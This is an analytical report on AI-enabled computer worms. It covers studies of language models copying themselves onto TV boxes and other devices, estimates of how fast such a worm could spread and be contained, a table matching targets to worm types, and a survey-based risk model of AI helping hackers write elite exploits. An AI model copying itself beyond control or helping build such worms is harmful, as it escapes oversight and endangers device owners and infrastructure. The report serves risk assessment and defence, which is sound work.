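Zhou and Freeman describe a floor, which is the least capable model that can do the whole job, and a ceiling, which is the most capable model that the devices can run. The floor is currently GLM-5.2 and the ceiling is a model of perhaps 30 billion parameters, so the devices cannot yet run a model that can do the whole job. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 would take up about 372 gigabytes, the entire memory of 93 TV boxes with 4 gigabytes each. Tom's Hardware says 4 gigabytes is a generous amount for such a box.

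Small models are also very slow on this hardware. Zhou and Freeman estimated that setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. They based this on the speed of the TV boxes and the number of tokens the models had needed in the set-up tests. For Gemma, at 0.39 tokens a second, that is about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. Nobody has timed a full set-up on real boxes, so the actual times could be quite different.

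The researchers then calculated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million boxes in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together, the copies would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of data-centre graphics chip. Tom's Hardware calls this unintimidating, since a few server blades of previous-generation graphics chips would deliver more. Forty such chips are enough to be useful, and the Toronto team ran all 15 of its simulated outbreaks on 30 chips. But the botnet's 133,000 copies would have to share that power, so each would take more than two seconds to produce a token.

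Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take AI agents around 6,300 years of work, at 28 hours per device. The arithmetic is right, but the copies would work in parallel. If each group of 15 boxes set up another group every 71 to 150 hours and nothing failed, it would take seven to 15 weeks, or about 17 doublings, for one group to become 133,000, with two million boxes in total.

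In practice, a model split across 15 TV boxes would often fail, because people often unplug their boxes and losing one stops the model unless the worm keeps spare copies of each piece. The boxes in the experiment were also on one local network. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real worm would have to connect boxes in different homes over the internet, which would make the model even slower.

A worm could look for better hardware instead. A good gaming PC can run a compressed version of the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's tests, although compression might make the model less reliable. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips. On the blog CleverHans, the Toronto researchers expect worms to benefit as more consumer devices become able to run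 language models. Weaker devices could send prompts to models running on these stronger ones. But the most powerful devices in most homes are computers, which are also the hardest to reach from outside the home network.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman predict that models of up to 30 billion parameters will be as capable as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecast is only a rough guide to replication. A small model that matches GLM-5.2 on general benchmarks might still make more mistakes over a long series of steps, and it would run just as slowly on a TV box. As of early December, there seemed to be no public report of a model this small completing the replication process. But it would not be very reassuring if such models arrived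 a few months later than predicted.

Some security experts think the study proves much less than its title implies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices had no password. He wrote that the "experiment was engineered to succeed" and that its results still did not support the headline.

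He is right that no small model copied itself from one household device to another. The objection about passwords is weaker, because most of the boxes in Kimwolf accepted commands from anyone who could reach them. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that this made the task easy and describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. It may matter more that the test left out home routers. The eight imitation devices could reach one another directly, while a worm on a real TV box would have to find a way into the next home.

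### Who would notice

Companies have security staff and monitoring software. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* share Jamieson O'Reilly's view that a large model crossing a company's network would attract attention. At home, usually nobody is watching the network, so the owner of an infected TV box might see films stutter and blame the internet connection.

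Internet providers are in a better position to detect and contain infections. A sudden download of several gigabytes to a household is not very suspicious, because films and games are just as large, but TV boxes that constantly exchange data with boxes in other homes would look odd. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that one remedy the Anthropic researchers recommend is for providers to quarantine infected customers until they fix the problem. When a provider quarantined customers infected with Mirai, it cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when it did not notify customers.

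Those figures can be used to estimate whether quarantine could stop a self-copying model. If infections end at a steady rate and 92% end within 14 days, the average device stays infected for about five and a half days with quarantine. Without notification, the average is about ten days. A worm that doubles every 71 hours dies out if devices stay infected for less than about four days on average. For a worm that doubles every 150 hours, the limit is about nine days. Quarantine would therefore stop the slower worm but not the faster one, and leaving customers to fix the problem without notification would stop neither.

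The comparison with Mirai may be too optimistic, because restarting a device removes Mirai but would not remove a worm that stored itself permanently on a box. However, losing one box can disable a group of 15, so the comparison may also be too pessimistic. Either way, household worms are slow enough for ordinary measures to make a difference. Manufacturers can also reduce the number of easy targets, for example by not using default passwords, which the UK no longer allows on household devices sold there.

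### What their loss would do

A ruined server can affect everyone who depends on it, whereas a ruined TV box affects only one household. If the machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage had all been home computers, the crash would have disrupted their owners' day, but most flights would have left on time.

Household devices can do more damage when attackers use them against other targets. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* reports that AISURU, a botnet run by the same group as Kimwolf, produced floods of up to 29.7 terabits a second. At its observed peak, the Slammer worm sent 55 million scans a second of 404 bytes each, or about 0.18 terabits a second. AISURU's largest flood was more than 160 times as large, and a botnet can aim all its traffic at one victim. Kimwolf's operators issued an estimated 1.7 billion attack commands in three days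 of November 2025.

A group of infected devices can also cause damage that its operators didn't intend. In February 2026, Kimwolf's operators tried to use I2P, a network for anonymous communication, as a backup way to control the devices they had infected. Krebs on Security reports that so many of these devices joined I2P at once that ordinary users could no longer connect.

A flood of traffic can take a bank's website offline, as happened at La Banque Postale, but the site comes back once the flood ends or engineers filter it out. A botnet of household devices is therefore a poor way to stop a bank from operating for weeks. It could do more harm by flooding a supplier that many companies share, as the attack on Dyn did in 2016.

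Routers are an exception among household devices because losing one cuts off the home's internet connection and often its phone. A worm that permanently disabled millions of routers would leave customers offline until replacement routers arrived, even though the provider's own network would be intact.

Phones could matter even more, because many people use them to pay in shops and confirm bank transfers. A worm that locked hundreds of millions of WeChat accounts might stop a large share of everyday payments in China without infecting any banks. WeChat's owner, Tencent, could probably restore the accounts from its own servers, which would shorten the disruption. A worm that wiped the phones would be much worse, but it would need further exploits.

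### Which targets suit which kind of worm

| Target | AI-built worm | AI-steered worm | Self-copying model | Harm when they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed servers | Easy to reach, but one exploit may not fit many of them | The best target | Can run a capable model, but only with suitable chips | Highest for banks, airlines and phone companies |
| Home computers | Very alike, but hard to reach by scanning | Hard to reach | The best hosts in most homes | Mostly to their owners |
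| Phones | Hard, unless a popular app has a flaw | Few mistakes in set-up to exploit | Too little memory for a capable model | Potentially high where people pay by phone |
| Routers and cameras | Easy | Easy, but AI adds little | Most are too weak | Floods and lost connections |
| Off-brand TV boxes | Easy once inside the home | Easy once inside the home, but AI adds little | Only in groups, and very slowly | Mostly floods |

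Cheap household devices are the easiest for an AI-built worm to infect, but attackers could already infect millions of them without AI. An AI that writes exploits matters more for servers and phones. Servers are the more worrying target of the two because they are easier to reach and their failure would usually do more harm. WeWorm shows that a popular phone app could rival servers as a target, since a single flaw exposed over a billion accounts to an attack that needed no action from their owners.

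An AI-steered worm would be most effective on servers, and would also do the most harm there. It works slowly, so it needs targets that are worth the time, and company networks have many weaknesses to try and passwords to steal. A captured server may also hold an API key that the worm can use to get more computing power. Infecting a TV box with an open interface requires no clever decisions, and a short script can do it in seconds.

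A self-copying model has no easy targets yet. Servers with powerful chips can run a model capable of continuing the attack, but they are few and their owners have reasons to guard them. Household devices are plentiful and badly defended, but the models that fit on them cannot yet carry out the whole attack. If small models improve as Zhou and Freeman expect, such a worm may survive more easily on household devices, because nobody could switch it off centrally. It would still do more harm on servers, where it would run faster and be closer to the systems that companies depend on.

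## What experts and forecasters estimate

Whether AI leads to a damaging worm also depends on who would want to release one, and how many of those people could build it. In the most detailed attempt to quantify this, Halstead and Righetti estimate how much more economic damage worms would do if AI let many more people develop elite exploits. They count only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did.

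### Why the exploit is the hard part

Every part of the definition of an elite exploit makes a worm more dangerous. The worm can spread without anyone clicking on something, and remote code execution lets it install itself and its payload on each new machine. Administrator privileges let it destroy backups and spread more easily through the rest of the network. It also has many targets because the vulnerable software is widely used.

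Halstead and Righetti argue that developing an elite exploit is harder than all the other work on a worm combined. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit behind the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya. A payload like the ones those worms carried now sells for about $1,000, whereas brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit and usually resell it to governments. If lone hackers could make elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

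The public record also suggests that few people can make elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti had Claude Opus 4.8 review a Google list of 287 zero-days that attackers had used since 2020. It found about nine elite exploits, five of them from 2025. Nearly all came from states or commercial spyware companies. Nobody outside the study has checked this classification.

Building the rest of a worm isn't trivial either, since no hobbyist produced a major one after EternalBlue leaked. WannaCry took between three and 25 months of one person's work, depending on the assumptions. However, an unidentified developer released a worm called EternalRocks within about a month of the leak. It used seven of the leaked NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two, but it had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down after it attracted press attention. An AI that can write elite exploits could probably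 help with the other tasks too, because they all require programming skill.

A worm may also do great damage without an elite exploit. Reviewers of the study suggested that an attacker could combine many weaker exploits, infect the computers of people who visit popular websites, or use AI to change the worm's code as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti accept that AI might make some of these methods possible sooner.

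### How the model works

The study divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that its members could build a data-destroying worm within a year, and the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it. They multiply the two to get the yearly chance of an attack from that class, then multiply that by the damage to get the expected damage, an average that accounts for how unlikely the attack is.

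For states at the level of North Korea and Iran, they put the chance of being able to develop an elite exploit at 33%, the chance of managing the rest of the work at about 100%, and willingness at 4%:

0.33 × 1.00 × 0.04 = 0.013

That is a 1.3% chance a year. If the worm did $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did, the expected damage would be about $130 million a year.

To combine the classes, the model works out the chance that none of them attacks and subtracts it from 1:

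P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where p₁ to p₅ are the yearly chances for the five classes. Halstead and Righetti's central estimates give about 4% a year without any further progress in AI.

The study then assumes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits. Without AI, it estimates a 0.1% chance that they could do so. It also estimates an 8% chance that they could manage the rest of the work and an 85% chance that at least one would be willing. Raising the 0.1% to 25% increases the yearly chance of an attack by such hackers from 0.007% to 1.7%.

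Even 1.7% could be much too low. The model treats everyone in a class as equally skilled, so the 8% is the chance that all of them can do the rest of the work. The survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 hackers at this level. If there are 10,000, and 8% of individuals can do the rest of the work, then about 200 people could build the whole worm with AI, and only one of them would have to be willing. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

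Across all five classes, the study estimates that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. For each group of forecasters, the top of the 90% range for expected damage is between ten and a hundred times the bottom. The model covers only the first attack because it is hard to predict whether that attack would lead to better security or to copycats.

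### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts took part, but two of the experts answered only a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, after Anthropic reported on the Chinese espionage group that used Claude, 13 superforecasters and four experts answered a second set of questions.

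Respondents considered two scenarios. In one, AI did not improve further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that the best AI models enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to find a vulnerability and write an elite exploit for it in three months of full-time work. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download these models and that they had no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI helps lone hackers |
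|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The experts and superforecasters agree fairly well that AI would multiply the risk by about three to five. They agree less about how large the risk would be without further AI progress. In that case, the experts' answers imply expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the first major attack, with a 90% range of $470 million to $12 billion. The superforecasters' answers imply $990 million, with a range of $110 million to $7.8 billion.

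The estimates of total damage are much higher, and Halstead and Righetti find the $10 billion and $15 billion figures implausible. Only two data-destroying worms since 2009 have done at least $1 billion of damage, and their combined damage averages a little under $1 billion a year.

Very unlikely disasters may explain much of the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage in the year, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. People find it hard to tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so the threefold to fivefold increase is probably more reliable than the dollar totals.

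### A worst case of about $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti produced the study's worst-case figure themselves rather than taking it from the survey. They imagined more destructive versions of the 2017 worms: WannaCry without its kill switch, NotPetya able to search the internet for new networks, and either worm exploiting a flaw that had no patch.

Before the kill switch, WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours. If it had continued at that pace, and none of the 400 million computers running older versions of Windows had been patched, the damage would have reached $66 billion after six more hours and almost $4 trillion after 13. Halstead and Righetti don't believe the higher figures, because targets run out and defenders disconnect machines. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has already shut down after losing a tenth of its computers loses less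 when the rest fail.

The study also scaled up Ukrainian officials' claims about NotPetya to the whole world. It estimated that the attack would have cost $408 billion if every country had lost the same share of its GDP as Ukraine. It also estimated that if 5% of the world's computers had been beyond repair, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $25 billion. But the study assumes that there are 2 billion computers, so replacing 5% of them would cost $50 billion.

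In 2019, the insurer Lloyd's estimated that a worm that arrives by email and infects between 250,000 and 613,000 companies would cost $85 billion to $193 billion. In its scenarios, the typical infected company loses about 15% of its computers. A worm that could spread without anyone clicking on anything might spread further.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case attack in 2017 would have caused about $100 billion in damage, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Security has improved since then, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit today. Governments and companies disagree about how much harm should trigger special precautions. California's AI safety law sets a threshold of $1 billion, which a repeat of NotPetya would easily exceed. OpenAI's safety framework covers abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, a level that only an attack close to the worst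 case would reach.

### Who would release a worm, and who could?

The table below shows the yearly chance of an attack without further AI progress, calculated by multiplying the study's median estimates of capability and willingness. These figures are only rough because they use medians, while the study's own simulations use the full spread of answers.

| Attackers | Study's authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
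|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lone professional hackers | Under 0.1% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one of these | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The experts, the superforecasters, and Halstead and Righetti all agree that some lone hackers would release a worm if they could, because there are so many of them. They disagree about larger groups. The median expert gave a 35% chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing in a given year, compared with 5% for the median superforecaster and 3% for Halstead and Righetti. For criminal gangs and other teams of that size, estimates of willingness range from 4% for Halstead and Righetti to 90% for superforecasters.

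The experts' median estimate for the most capable states implies an attack about every three years, but the study found only one example between 1998 and 2023, NotPetya. Only four experts answered these questions, so one or two people could have shifted the median a lot. States also have reasons to avoid such attacks. NotPetya spread to Russian companies, and a state that uses an exploit in a worm can no longer use it quietly for spying. A war between major powers could change this. Halstead and Righetti are not very confident in their low estimates for states and gangs.

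The experts' answers are also somewhat inconsistent. They imply a 38% chance of an attack, but when asked directly about a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, the median expert gave about a 12% chance. Perhaps they expected most worms to do less damage. They also answered the two sets of questions months apart, and half as many took part the second time.

Respondents also disagreed about skill, mostly about attackers of middling capability. The median expert gave teams of about ten a 1% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit within a year, while the median superforecaster gave them 25%. For states such as North Korea, some experts put the chance at 1% to 5% and several put it above 50%. North Korea's use of a leaked exploit in WannaCry doesn't settle the question, since it may have had none of its own or may have been saving its own for espionage.

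The most capable states can almost certainly develop elite exploits already, so AI would change little for them. It would help a gang that is willing to release a worm but can't yet build one far more.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws. Attackers can then use it to write exploits, and software companies can use it to write patches. But users still have to install the patches, and AI has sped that up less. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better models to increase the risk for between two weeks and three months after their release, while users are still installing patches.

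They think it takes between two weeks and three months for 90% of the users of widely used software to install a patch. People can move faster when they are frightened. During attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of them within ten days and over 92% within 23 days. Verizon's figures and the slow response to the PHP flaws suggest such speed is unusual.

Defenders have a better chance in the longer run, because they can use AI to remove flaws before they release software. Halstead and Righetti think this might start to help after six to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. How much it helps depends partly on whether attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. If different models and methods find different flaws, attackers may still have plenty to use after defenders fix the ones they found.

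The risk also depends on who has the AI. An AI that makes attacks easier could still reduce the number of worms if the only attackers who had it were states that didn't want to release one, because defenders would be fixing flaws in the meantime. The same AI would be much more dangerous if 100,000 lone hackers had it.

### Safeguards and early access

The survey also asked whether two policies would reduce the risk, compared with letting anyone download the models without safeguards. Under the first, companies keep the models on their own servers and train them to refuse requests for exploits. Under the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three carefully vetted groups of security testers get unrestricted access for four months, and then anyone can download the models.

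The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, because more capable ones could get round the refusals, or steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to fix everything the AI found, and some thought releasing the model afterwards would cancel out much of the benefit.

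For the first policy, respondents had to assume that open-weight models in 2026 were no better than the best ones of August 2024. But open-weight models have become much better since then, and GLM-5.2 can direct a self-spreading attack in a simple test. Refusals by commercial models help less when attackers have a capable alternative, so the survey probably overstates how much this policy would help now.

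Anthropic's handling of Mythos resembles the early-access policy without the final public release. Halstead and Righetti report that Anthropic initially gave the model to about 150 vetted organisations. It now offers Fable 5.2 to the public with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and security organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. This gives defenders a head start only until someone releases an open-weight model that is equally good at writing exploits.

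### What the estimates leave out

The survey's small size is a weakness. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the argument but did not discuss their answers with one another. Most questions were about a hypothetical situation, so nobody can check later who was right. There is also little evidence about attackers' motives.

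The study also leaves out worms that change their own code after release, including AI-steered worms like the one Guan and colleagues built. It doesn't count worms that only build botnets or only clog networks, as Slammer did. The dollar figures cover the whole economy, so they don't show how likely a worm is to stop banks, airlines or phone companies. A worm could do $10 billion of damage to factories and shipping companies without stopping any payment network.

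### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to give lone hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. (Another part of the study gives 2032 and 2030.) Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative, because AI became much better at writing exploits soon after the survey.

In early 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview then produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

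Mythos also built an exploit that remotely takes full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system, without any action by a user. It would count as an elite exploit if more machines ran FreeBSD. The PHP exploit and WeWorm, later in the year, had far more potential targets but gave an attacker only limited control. Combining WeWorm with the other flaws that Calif has reported would apparently meet the full definition of an elite exploit.

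However, the survey's condition was about moderately skilled people working alone, but specialists produced these results. No public trial seems to have tested lone hackers. The condition also assumed models that anyone could download, and all three open-weight models that Hacktron tested failed to adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. The best restricted models may already be good enough, but open-weight models probably weren't as of this autumn. They are only months behind, though, so they could plausibly reach this level in 2027, well before either median date.

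The 41% and 15% estimates assumed an ability that no AI had at the end of 2025, so they were not forecasts for the real 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a worm that did $10 billion of damage this year. That fits the lower estimates for a year without AI progress, but a year without such a worm would also be fairly likely if the true risk were several times higher.

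### Other forecasts and opinions

GovAI's survey seems to be the only public one on AI-enabled worms. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a related method, which its developers have used to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts estimate how a given score on a standard test of AI ability would change each part of an attack, such as how often attackers try it. The developers can then update the estimate whenever a new AI model's score comes out. GovAI asked about one fixed level of ability, so its results are hard to apply to an AI model that falls slightly short of that level.

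It is also hard to say whether an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year in damage from worms would noticeably increase the worldwide total for cybercrime. Current estimates of that total vary widely, according to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*.

Other prominent statements are opinions without probabilities. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that AI-powered attacks could cost economies billions and that the spread of these abilities may be inevitable, citing reports that people had used Mythos without permission. Scientific American reports the Toronto team's view that the world is not prepared for AI-powered worms and that "the risk is enormous". The team has seen such a worm work in a laboratory, so its opinion deserves attention, but the experiment can't show how many people would release one.
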